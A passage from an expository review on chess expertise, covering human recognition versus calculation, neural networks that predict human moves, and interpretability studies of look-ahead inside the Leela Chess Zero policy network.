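Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tried to identify these familiar groups. They had three players, from a master to a novice, copy a position in plain view and rebuild others from memory after seeing them for five seconds. They treated the pieces a player placed between two glances at the board, or between two long pauses, as one unit, called a chunk. A chunk typically contains three or four pieces. In their theory, a master has tens of thousands of chunks in long-term memory, and each can bring typical moves to mind. The sample was very small, and the master was out of practice.

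The theory also had trouble explaining how much masters remember. In the theory, short-term memory held about seven chunks, but when Gobet and Simon (1996) showed players up to five boards in a row, for five seconds each, the strong players recalled more pieces than seven chunks could contain. They proposed that experts also store templates, which *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* describes as larger structures with a fixed core and slots for details. A template might hold the usual placement of pieces in a particular opening, with slots for the few that vary.

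Herbert Simon concluded from this work that intuition in general is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer. If Simon is right, the expert does not go through a hidden chain of reasoning when choosing an intuitive move.

### How practice compiles reasoning into a rule

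An expert who recognizes a move without reasoning may still have reasoned through such moves while learning. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, trace the idea to early research on telegraph operators, who first learned to produce letters automatically, then words, then whole phrases. In the early 1980s, the psychologist John Anderson proposed a mechanism he called knowledge compilation. He described a skill as a set of rules of the form "if the situation is A, do B". A beginner works from general rules and has to recall the relevant facts at each step. With practice, these facts become part of the rules themselves, and rules that regularly follow one another merge. If one rule leads from A to B and the next from B to C, the merged rule leads from A straight to C, and B no longer occurs.

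A player who meets Karpov's position against Unzicker for the first time might reason that Black lacks space, so White should prevent a rook trade, and can do so by blocking the file with a bishop. A player who has worked through several such positions might apply a single rule, which is to put a defended bishop in front of the enemy rook when they have more space and rooks face each other on the only open file. The second player chooses the same move but need not think about trades or space.

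This complicates the idea of unstated reasoning, because an expert using the merged rule would be applying an answer-level heuristic, just like a network that learned the rule from recorded games. But an expert who once worked through the steps can often recover them when a position doesn't quite fit the rule. Deng and colleagues' networks also started from written steps and gradually lost them, whereas a network trained only on moves never has the steps.

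A merged rule can also keep a player from finding a better move. In 2008, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong players a position with two ways to force checkmate, a well-known pattern that takes five moves and a less familiar mate in three. Players who saw the familiar solution said they were looking for a shorter one, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking back at the squares involved in the familiar one. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar pattern no longer worked, players of the same strength found the mate in three.

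The best prediction for such players is the familiar mate. In this case, a network that had learned only the pattern would match their actual moves better than a chess engine, which would find the faster win.

In 2009, Daniel Kahneman, known for his research on errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, known for defending expert intuition, agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must be regular enough for its cues to predict what happens, and the person must have had the opportunity to learn those regularities. A person's confidence in an intuition is not a reliable guide to whether it is right. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that feedback must be immediate and accurate.

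Chess meets both conditions well, because the rules never change and players can find out after a game where they went wrong. But some positions are too unusual for anyone to have learned their regularities.

### How much do experts lose when they have less time?

If experts choose moves mainly by recognition, having less time should hurt their play only a little. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon tested this using the results of Garry Kasparov, then world champion, who sometimes played a national team of about six players of roughly grandmaster strength simultaneously. He had only a fraction of his usual time for each move, but his results were only slightly worse than in ordinary tournaments. They took this as evidence that he relied mainly on recognition.

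Critics disputed the word "slightly". Vidulich and Tsang report that Kasparov's rating fell from 2750 to 2646 in these matches, which would have moved him from first in the world to about 60th. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2750 would score about 65% against one rated 2646. Gobet later added four more matches and reported a median rating of 2682. The middle half of the results covered a range of about 200 points, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Playing six games at once also leaves some time to calculate. If each game allowed three minutes a move, Kasparov would have had half a minute for each board.

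Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) used a computer to count blunders, usually defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best available. They compared games between the same grandmasters at normal speed, in rapid play and in blindfold play, where the players cannot see the board. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves at normal speed, 6.85 in rapid games and 7.63 in blindfold games. Chabris and Hearst concluded that calculation matters more than Chase and Simon had thought.

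Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. The players had about a sixth of their normal time in rapid games, yet blundered only 36.5% more often. He argued that if strength came mainly from calculation, blunders should have increased more. But his argument depends on how much time the players lost. He puts rapid games at under 30 seconds a move, while Vidulich and Tsang put them at about a minute, which would leave players about a third of their normal time. He also pointed out that recognition theories predict some decline in play too, and that nobody can say whether 36.5% is large without blunder rates for weaker players or a numerical prediction from either theory.

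He also objected that counting large blunders misses the many small errors that often lose top games. Vidulich and Tsang measured errors of all sizes in 104 pairs of games. In each pair, the same two players, from a group of 20 grandmasters, met once at normal speed (about three minutes a move) and once in blitz (about 7.5 seconds a move). In the slow games, 20% of moves were worse than the computer's choice, by an average of 0.98 pawns, and the average loss across all moves was 0.20 pawns. In blitz, 27% were worse, by an average of 1.45 pawns, and the average loss across all moves was 0.38 pawns. This average loss was higher in blitz for 18 of the 20 players.

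The average error therefore nearly doubled when players had one twenty-fourth of the time. The extra 0.18 pawns per move adds up to more than five pawns over 30 moves, which would decide almost any game if only one player were short of time. Someone who thinks recognition comes first can still say that most of the skill survived. These results rule out the idea that calculation adds little at the top level, but they can't measure how much recognition and calculation each contribute.

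Vidulich and Tsang also looked at 11 world championship matches between seven champions, who had 150 minutes for their first 40 moves. From move 21 to move 40, they moved faster and faster and their errors grew. Just after move 40, when they received more time, they slowed down and their errors fell. Moves that took less than a minute were better on average than slower ones, except in the last five moves before the deadline. The champions apparently knew when a position didn't need thought, and made mistakes when the clock forced them to hurry. Some of the quick moves may have come from calculation done while the opponent was thinking.

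### First thoughts and final choices

Jerad Moxley and colleagues (2012) separated recognition from calculation within a single decision. They gave players five minutes to find the best move in tactical positions while thinking aloud, and a computer rated both the first move mentioned and the final choice. The final moves were better for both stronger and weaker players, especially in difficult positions. The table gives the share of decisions in which players chose the first move they had mentioned, as Vidulich and Tsang report it.

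| Position | Stronger players (average rating 2194) | Weaker players (average rating 1836) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73% | 50% |
| Difficult | 22% | 25% |

In easy positions, the stronger players usually kept their first idea, but in difficult ones they abandoned it about as often as the weaker players did.

Researchers who emphasise recognition have two replies. First, the stronger players in this study were well below grandmaster level, and *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) found that near-experts gained from more time but masters did not. Second, *Intuition in chess* argues that intuition shows more in how quickly a player judges a position than in the first move that comes to mind. Its players, from candidate masters to world-class grandmasters, saw each position for five seconds and then judged which side stood better. Skill explained nearly 44% of the variation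 in their errors, compared with 15% of the variation in move quality in Moxley's study. This is good evidence that strong players understand a position almost at once. But a player can see that White stands better without knowing which move keeps the advantage, and a game record contains only the move.

### Skill and depth of search

De Groot's finding that grandmasters search no more than other good players has not held up as a general rule. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) gave players more complex positions and found that stronger players looked further ahead, searched faster and considered more positions. For strong masters, some of these measures were ten times as high as in earlier studies. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* gives two reasons why de Groot could have missed this. Most of his analyses compared grandmasters with candidate masters, who are already very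 strong, and the positions varied in complexity between studies. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that experts adapt, relying on recognition in simple positions or under time pressure and searching deeply when necessary.

In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated de Groot's procedure with 22 players and two positions. Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the weaker players, and both groups searched much faster than players in earlier studies. The researchers still found that the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions and fitted models based on pattern recognition.

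Chess is so complicated that it is hard to tell from a player's moves how far ahead the player looked. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a simpler game, in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. Their model scores a position by counting simple patterns, such as three in a row, and then searches the most promising continuations, sometimes overlooking a pattern, as people do. After being fitted to each person, it predicted 41% of that person's moves in positions not used for fitting, far better than chance. Its search also matched where people looked on the board.

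Thirty people then played the game over five sessions, and their ratings rose by about 90 points. The researchers attributed 36 points of this to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. The players also became slightly worse at weighing the patterns, which lowered their ratings by about 7 points. Their estimated planning depth rose from about five moves to about six, although they moved faster in later sessions. In a mobile app, 1,000 users also came to plan deeper and overlook fewer patterns, but they became better at weighing patterns.

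These players were beginners at a new game, so the study is better evidence of how people improve over a few hours than of how masters play. The planning depths are also estimates from a model, and they are lower if the model stops searching once further search is unlikely to change its choice. In a separate experiment, players with more time per move planned further ahead but played no better. In the model, this is because they also overlooked more patterns.

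Skilled players were also better at remembering the patterns that the model uses to score positions. van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that sharper recognition lets a player evaluate more positions per second and so plan further ahead. Chase and Simon had earlier described a similar process, in which each position a master imagines brings up new patterns that suggest the next moves to consider. Gobet built this into a computer model called SEARCH. At about grandmaster level, 62% of the moves it considers come from templates, 23% from chunks and 15% from general rules. These figures describe the model, not human players, but they show how recognition can supply most of the moves in a calculation without replacing it.

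### What the recorded move leaves out

When experts recognise the right move, an imitator may only need to learn the same patterns. Experts probably choose many moves this way, but fewer than the speed of their play suggests. In the world championship games, players spent a minute or more on about 85% of moves 11 to 25, though they may have spent much of that time confirming a first idea. An imitator that reproduced only the stronger players' first thoughts would have matched 73% of their final moves in Moxley's easy positions and 22% in the difficult ones.

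A network might do better than this because its patterns need not be the ones that people notice first. But a calculated move depends on lines that the record does not contain. Suppose a player wants to capture a pawn with a rook, sees that this would let the opponent give checkmate along the back row, and makes a quiet king move instead. The game score contains only the king move. A king with no escape square is such a common danger that a network could learn the pattern from enough games. But if the capture fails only because of an unusual arrangement of pieces five moves later, the training games may contain nothing similar. A network that can't work out that line is likely to predict the capture that the expert rejected.

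## Predicting the moves of strong chess and Go players

Game records contain millions of positions, each followed by the move a player chose. Imitation learning trains a model to output what an expert did in each recorded situation. For board games the model is usually a policy network, which takes a position and gives a probability to each possible move. Training lowers the log loss on the recorded move, just as training a language model lowers the log loss on the next token in a text.

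A policy network picks its move in one forward pass. Researchers can add explicit search and check whether that predicts people's moves better. If it does, search supplies something that the players' choices depended on and the network lacked.

### Go networks from 2014 to 2016

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround territory. In December 2014, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey reported networks that predicted 41% of expert moves in one collection of games and 44% in another. The same month, Chris Maddison and colleagues reported 55% with a 12-layer network, about as accurate as a strong human player (6 dan). Without search, the network beat the traditional program GNU Go in 97% of games. It also played about as well as a program that simulated a million or more positions before each move.

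AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began with a 13-layer policy network trained on about 30 million positions from an online Go server. This network predicted 57.0% of expert moves, compared with 55.7% when it saw only the board and the recent moves. The extra inputs included the results of hand-coded calculations, such as whether a ladder (a long forced chase of threatened stones) would succeed. The network therefore did slightly better when a program calculated some of the sequences for it, though the other extra inputs may account for part of the 1.3-point gain.

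These results suggested that a network can learn much of expert play by mapping positions to moves, but it can predict most moves without playing like the person who made them. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that Go networks trained only to imitate have reached no more than a middling expert level on online servers, although they learned from much stronger players' games. AlphaGo itself used search to choose its moves, with the policy network suggesting which ones to explore.

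### Search that stays close to human play

In 2020, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues released Maia, a set of nine policy networks for chess. Each learned from the games of players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900, on the online site Lichess. Maia predicted human moves better than any earlier system, but its strongest version played well below the people it imitated.

Jacob and colleagues added a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many trial lines from the current position. At each step of a trial, it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

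$$Q(a) + c\,\tau(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $N(a)$ is the number of trials that have used the move so far, $Q(a)$ is their average result, and $\tau(a)$ is the policy network's probability for the move. At the end of each trial, a network estimates who is winning, and the search updates its averages. The move with the most trials becomes the prediction.

The constant $c$ sets how much the policy counts. When $c$ is large, the trials mostly follow the moves people tend to play. When it is small, they go wherever the estimated results are best. The outcome approximately maximises

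$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda\, D(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the search's own distribution over moves, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the price $\lambda$ rises with $c$. The search looks for good moves but pays for departing from the human policy.

The table shows the percentage of moves predicted correctly with 50 trials per position. The Go network learned from professional games.

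| Players predicted | No search | $c=10$ | $c=5$ | $c=2$ | $c=1$ | $c=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

Search improved every network's predictions when it stayed close to human play, but made them worse when it moved too far away. The best gain grew from 0.2 points at 1100, barely more than noise, to 1.1 points at 1900. Gains were larger still when a network predicted players stronger than those it had learned from. Many search settings also made the networks much stronger players. With some settings, a network won over 90% of games against the same network without search while still predicting human moves better.

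This is good evidence that strong players' moves depend partly on looking ahead in a way these policy networks had not learned. But the gain is small, and the networks were modest by current standards.

### Inferring how much a player calculated

A fixed number of trials treats every player as if they calculated equally far. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, let the number vary and inferred it from the moves. If $s$ is the position and $\beta$ the number of trials, the model's prediction is

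$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_\beta P(\beta)\,P(a \mid s, \beta)$$

This is the same latent-variable equation, with the amount of calculation, $\beta$, as the unstated part. Summing over $\beta$ takes little extra compute, because a search of 100 trials also produces the results of every smaller search.

The first test of the method used artificial agents that searched mazes to a depth of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps. The method recovered those depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' moves. The usual alternative, which treats limited ability as random noise around the best choice, predicted 20%.

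A small policy network predicted 42.1% of moves in human chess games. The same network predicted 43.6% with 100 trials, and the version with inferred budgets predicted 44.2%. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, for players facing stronger opponents and for games with more time on the clock.

One would expect this pattern if the budgets measured calculation, but a larger budget only means that the moves resemble those of a longer search. A player who recognises good moves at once would get a large budget too. The effect of the clock is harder to explain by recognition alone, since players with more time presumably know the same patterns.

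### ALLIE and the newest chess networks

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes ALLIE, a system that treats a chess game as a text in which each move is a token. Its network started from the parameters of a GPT-2 language model and was trained on 91 million blitz games. It predicts the next move, who will win and how long the player will think. Its predicted thinking times correlated with the actual times at 0.70, so it had learned fairly well which positions make people stop and think.

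ALLIE's search runs more trials in positions where the model predicts a person would think longer, averaging about 50 per position.

The next table compares systems on the same 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games. The test leaves out each player's first five moves and anything after a clock falls below 30 seconds. *UniMaia* (2026) notes that such exclusions are common, because memorised openings and time scrambles add noise. The figures for Maia use the network closest to the player's rating. Maia-3 comes from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026).

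| System | Sees earlier moves | Search | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | no | no | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | no | no | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 (general language model) | yes | no | 53.7% |
| ALLIE, policy alone | yes | no | 55.7% |
| ALLIE with search | yes | yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, 23 million parameters | yes | no | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, 79 million parameters | yes | no | 57.1% |

As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the company did not train GPT-3.5 specifically to play chess. Training on web text, which includes game scores, was enough for it to predict blitz players' moves better than networks built for that task. However, it has far more parameters than Maia and could also see the earlier moves.

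Earlier moves seem to help prediction much more than search does. In *Otter* (2026), a network that saw only the position predicted 47.6% of moves, while the full model, which also used the game's history and the players' time, predicted 55.2%. Maia-3 improved substantially when it could see up to seven previous positions, but did not improve significantly with more. Under the rules of chess, the history is almost irrelevant to which move is best, but it helps to predict a person's move because earlier moves give clues to their plan. Once Karpov has put his bishop on a7, for example, a reader can expect his rooks to line up behind it.

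### A capture that fails to a short tactic

Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on a1, a knight on d2 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on c8, a bishop on b5 and pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h7. White is to move and is a pawn down. White's rook can take the undefended pawn on a7.

The capture looks natural. White's rook would leave the back row, but the knight can return to f1 to block a check there. So a player or network that has learned the usual back-row pattern might evaluate the king as safe.

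The line goes 1.Rxa7 Rc1+. White's king has no free square and nothing can take the rook, so White has to play 2.Nf1. Black then plays 2...Rxf1, which is checkmate because the bishop on b5 protects the rook. A quiet move such as 1.h3 prevents this mate by giving the king an escape square on h2.

If the bishop stood on c6 instead, White could safely take the pawn. A policy network therefore has to connect the bishop's diagonal with a square that is empty now but will hold a knight, then a rook, within three moves, counting both players' moves.

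Suppose a policy gives the capture 70% and 1.h3 10%. If the player saw the mate and chose 1.h3, the policy's loss is 3.3 bits. A model that worked out the line and gave 1.h3 60% would have a loss of only 0.7 bits. But weaker players often miss such mates, and if the player took the pawn, a model that had ruled out the capture would do much worse than the policy that missed the mate. A good predictor needs to find the line and estimate whether this player would have found it.

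### Why search adds so little to the average

ALLIE's search raised its accuracy by only 0.2 points, possibly because few recorded moves depend on calculation. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) gives the best evidence on this. Carlson took the 16 moves to which Maia-3 gives the highest probability, had the chess engine Stockfish evaluate each by search, and trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using the resulting scores. He also trained a copy on the same data without the scores, so comparing the two networks shows how much the scores help.

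The engine's scores reduced the log loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 on Lichess and by 9.6% for players rated above 3000. Carlson sorted about 49,000 of these players' moves by whether the engine rated Maia-3's top prediction at least a pawn worse than the best move.

This happened in only about 5% of positions. The players avoided the mistake 69% of the time, but they chose the engine's best move just 35% of the time. Always predicting Maia-3's favourite move in these positions would be right about 31% of the time, so switching to the engine's best move would gain roughly 4 points on 5% of positions, or about 0.2 points overall. The agreement with ALLIE's gain is partly a coincidence, since the players and the searches differ, but it shows how calculation can matter in a game and barely change average accuracy.

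The effect is clearer in log loss, where those 5% of positions account for about a third of the total reduction. Carlson emphasises a 41% reduction on positions where Maia-3's top prediction was a mistake and the player found the engine's best move. That figure is hard to interpret, because any model that gives engine moves more probability will do well on positions selected because the player chose one. Where the player chose something else, the scores made the predictions slightly worse.

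Average accuracy also hides differences in playing strength. Zhang and colleagues had versions of ALLIE play people online and estimated their ratings against opponents rated 2500. ALLIE's policy played at about 2260 when it always chose its most likely move. A search with a fixed number of trials reached 2318, and one that varied the number of trials with predicted thinking time reached 2528. The two kinds of search predicted human moves equally well, at 55.9%, but differed by 210 points in strength. One bad move can lose a game but has little effect on accuracy averaged over many moves.

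Another explanation is that better policy networks already capture much of what search used to add. Search improved Maia's prediction of players rated 1900 by 1.1 points, but it helped ALLIE only with players rated 2300 or above. Maia-3 without search is more accurate than ALLIE with it, and its advantage over earlier systems grows with the players' rating. Carlson found that adding the engine made almost no difference on moves that give checkmate, which Maia-3 already predicted well. These networks may have learned to look ahead internally, or they may have learned enough patterns that they don't need to. Their accuracy on human moves is consistent with both possibilities.

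The absorption is incomplete for the strongest players, although Carlson's results at the very top may overstate how much they calculate. Maia-3 saw few games above 2600, so the engine may be making up for a lack of examples. Undetected cheaters who copy an engine would also produce the same gain over Maia-3. Carlson removed known bots and flagged accounts, which supplied at least three quarters of the raw data above 3000. The gain was also larger when players had under 10 seconds left than when they had over a minute, which is surprising if it comes from their own calculation. But Maia-3 was not trained on moves made in time trouble, so it may predict them badly.

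His results in Go avoid the worry about cheating. Adding search reduced the log loss on professionals' moves by 1.8% for games from 2014 and 2015, when no publicly available program played at their level, and by 2.2% for games from 2025. It made no difference for amateurs. This supports the idea that search helps when players calculate better than the policy network does, although there was much less data for Go professionals than for chess.

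Players with the same rating often prefer different sound moves, so much of the remaining error probably has little to do with calculation. Training on one person's games can reduce this error. According to Carlson, earlier work with Maia gained 4 to 5 points this way for players with at least 5,000 games. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), which started from Maia-2, gained only 0.5 points.

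### Training on the expert's calculations

If the missing calculation is the problem, one remedy is to record it. Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, did this with experts that are computer programs, whose intermediate steps are easy to save. Ordinary imitation learns the action $a$ directly from the situation $s$. Procedure cloning also learns the expert's intermediate results $x_0, \dots, x_L$. In the simplest version, each one depends only on the one before:

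$$P(a, x \mid s) = P(a \mid x_L)\,\prod_{\ell=1}^{L} P(x_\ell \mid x_{\ell-1})\; P(x_0 \mid s)$$

At test time the network generates the intermediate results itself and then acts on the last of them.

In their simplest experiment, the expert solved mazes by breadth-first search, which spreads outwards from the start one step at a time until it reaches the goal and then traces the route back. The training data included a snapshot of the search after each step. On larger mazes that the networks had not seen, the network trained to copy actions never reached the goal, while the one trained by procedure cloning always did. Both did well on the training mazes, so the copying network was large enough to store the right actions but had not learned a method that worked on new mazes.

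The researchers also trained a network to predict the search snapshots as a side task, while still choosing its action directly. This helped on small mazes but not on large ones. Learning to predict the search was apparently not enough, because the network also had to use it to choose its action. But procedure cloning runs the network once per search step, so some of its advantage comes from doing more computation before it acts.

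The gain was smaller in a simulated task where two robot arms swept particles into bowls. The intermediate result was the position the expert was aiming for, and the score rose from 78.2% for the previous best method to 83.9%. In a set of simplified Atari games, the expert used Monte Carlo tree search, and the network learned to predict the final position of the best line found and then the moves leading to it, in reverse order. This network generalised better than one trained to copy actions when the researchers added randomness or made the games harder. It also beat the search it had learned from, which performed poorly with the added randomness.

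Yang and colleagues say that the method takes extra computation and requires someone to decide how to write down the expert's procedure. For human games, that procedure is usually unknown. Lichess records how long a player thought, and de Groot's volunteers described some of their thinking aloud, but neither source gives a full account of the lines a player examined.

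## Look-ahead inside chess networks trained to output moves

A chess engine's search follows known rules, so researchers can rerun it and see every position it examined, which they can't do with a person's calculation. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a strong free engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Its developers train the network to output, in one forward pass, the move preferences produced by a search of hundreds of positions. The training data contain those preferences but not the lines of play that led to them.

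### How a search becomes a training target

Leela produces its training data by playing against itself. For any position, its network outputs a policy and the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Before each move, the engine runs many trial lines, a procedure that Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) describe in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. The trials work much like those that Jacob and colleagues used to predict human moves. The engine scores checkmates exactly and otherwise uses the network's estimate of each new position. It stops searching once further trials barely change how it divides its visits among the moves. When Sandmann and colleagues reran the search on chess puzzles, this took a median of 800 to 900 visits.

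Each move's share of the visits becomes the training target. If $N(a)$ is the number of visits to move $a$ and $\pi(a)$ the probability the policy gives it, the loss is

$$-\sum_a \frac{N(a)}{\sum_b N(b)}\,\log \pi(a)$$

This is the log loss averaged over all the legal moves in proportion to their visits.

In the earlier position, White's rook can take a pawn on a7, but the capture allows a short mate. In this example, with invented figures, the policy gives the capture 70%, the quiet 1.h3 10% and all other moves together 20%. Early trials mostly follow the capture. Once some of them reach the mate, the capture's average result drops and later trials go to other moves. After 800 trials, 60 might have gone to the capture, 600 to 1.h3 and 140 to the rest, so the target is 7.5%, 75% and 17.5%, with no record of the check, the knight's block or the mate. Counting the other moves as one, the policy's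 loss is 2.9 bits, compared with 1.0 for a policy that matches the target.

Training Leela to predict search results is an unusually clean case of predicting a conclusion without its derivation. The target depends only on the position, an earlier network, the search settings and a little random noise, whereas a human player's move depends partly on taste and on what the player overlooked. The target also covers every legal move, not just the one played. Because the search starts from a network's guesses, the new information in the target is how the search corrected them. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network in the studies of Leela's internals learned from searches guided by an earlier model.

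### Traces of a move not yet played

Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network without search. It has 15 layers and treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what it represents at a particular square. A bot playing without search, using a slightly smaller Leela policy network, has reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on Lichess.

In one puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. They wanted to know whether the network already represents the rook's move to h4 while it is choosing the knight move.

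The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept 22,500. They discarded any puzzle where a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves, because simple patterns might be enough to solve it. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%. The remaining positions are difficult and have one clear line, and Leela solves all of them.

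The activation patching experiments changed one detail of each position, such as adding or removing a pawn, so that Leela's preferred move no longer worked but the small network's output hardly changed. Activations from the changed position were then copied into the original, one square and one layer at a time. The most important square was the one with the changed detail in early layers, the one where the third move would land in middle layers, and the one where the first move lands in late layers. On average, patching the third move's square in layer 10 reduced the odds of the correct move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The most influential of the other 61 squares had less than a third of that effect, measured in log odds.

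The network also has attention heads that carry information between these squares. One head in layer 12 often moves information from the third move's square to the first move's. It has 4,096 connections, one for each pair of squares. Cutting only the connection between those two squares reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a 50% probability to below 18%. Other heads attend along the paths of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. In puzzles with longer lines, Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the piece that makes the third move from reading its future square. This had at least as large an effect in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces did little. The network therefore seems to use its general mechanism for rook moves to work out where a rook could move from h4. This is the best evidence for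 look-ahead in the study, because a memorised pattern of sacrifice and mate wouldn't need that step.

A probe that starts from the first move's square predicted the third move with 92% accuracy after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of the network with random parameters. The 92% applies only to hard puzzles with a nearly forced line that Leela solves. In 83% of these puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. All the effects were weaker in the remaining 17%. The study shows that look-ahead occurs, but it can't show how often the network uses it in ordinary positions.

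### Longer lines and competing lines

Cruz (2025) sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square and tested deeper lines in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. The attention head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player's next move lands elsewhere. In puzzles where all three moves land on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. The layer 12 head also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more when it doesn't.

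The fifth move's square affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. Cruz describes the network as considering moves up to the seventh, but the evidence for the seventh is weak. A probe for it did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network, and patching its square had a small effect.

The effect of a future square depended on the same patterns at different depths. A sacrifice followed by a move to a new square had the largest effect whether it came at moves one to three or three to five, though the ranking of patterns was less clear at move seven. One would expect a procedure, rather than a list of memorised tactics, to reuse the same parts for later moves. But this consistency has exceptions, and Cruz acknowledges that these methods can't settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

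Search also involves comparing lines, which Jenner and colleagues did not test. Cruz looked for puzzles where Leela's output favored two first moves, each with a clear continuation, and found only about 600 among 4 million. Disrupting the square where one line's third move would land often made the other line's first move more likely. This suggests that the network compares the consequences of two lines at once, although the effects were small and each type of puzzle had at most about 100 examples. Evidence about the opponent's moves is weaker, because probes could decode them but patching their squares had little direct effect.

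### Winning moves that the last layer rejects

A network may contain look-ahead without acting on it. Sandmann and colleagues adapted the logit lens to the same Leela network. To see which move the network favoured at a given layer, they removed the contributions of all later layers and passed the vectors for all 64 squares to the policy output. The resulting players' ratings rose with depth, from about 1030 halfway through the network to 1670 at the next-to-last layer and 2268 at the last.

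They then looked for "forgotten" puzzles, which an earlier layer solved but the full network did not. On 10,000 ordinary Lichess puzzles, the full network solved 88.6%. Going by their published percentages, about 450 of the remaining 1,140 (40%) were forgotten. An earlier layer might have found the answer by luck, so they also built a stricter set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. In this set, the network had to give each later winning move more than 50% probability once the earlier moves had been played.

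In 87% of these puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead. Its value output rates the position after the solution above the position after its chosen move 97% of the time. The network still shows internal signs of look-ahead on these puzzles. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Cutting the single connection in the layer 12 head also lowered the probability of the right move, as it did in solved puzzles. But this evidence doesn't show that every forgotten solution came from look-ahead. Among puzzles where the solution ranked first at the next-to-last layer and patching had detected look-ahead, cutting the connection removed the solution from first place in only 30%. Other connections may account for the rest, or the earlier layers may be biased toward aggressive moves, which are usually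 right in puzzles.

To explain the change, Sandmann and colleagues used the evaluation rules of an old version of the Stockfish engine to measure how each layer's preferred moves affect features such as the safety of the player's king. The late layers increasingly favour safe moves. The researchers then steered the network at the next-to-last layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the forgotten set. On the 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had solved before.

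This is good causal evidence that caution contributes to the failures. But with the same steering, the network solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so part of the gain may come from making it more aggressive on a test where aggressive moves are often correct.

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the training target caused the failures, as it could have if the original self-play search had favored safe moves. They reran that search on each forgotten puzzle. On average, it put 93.1% of its visits on the winning move, which received the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. The target would therefore have favored the winning move, but the network probably never trained on these positions.

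The next table shows each layer's loss against the reconstructed targets, converted to bits, and suggests why training produced the override anyway.

| Puzzles | Number | Loss at next-to-last layer | Loss at final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 23,601 | 1.48 | 0.75 |
| Forgotten | 8,648 | 2.48 | 3.21 |

The final layer raises the loss on forgotten puzzles by as much as it lowers it on solved ones, but there are nearly three times as many solved puzzles, so the average loss over both sets falls from 1.75 to 1.41 bits. Ordinary games contain fewer winning sacrifices than puzzles do, so a preference for cautious moves probably helps even more in those games. Training minimizes the average log loss, and a network can reduce that average by learning a general preference that sometimes overrides a correct calculation.

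### How strong a network can be without search

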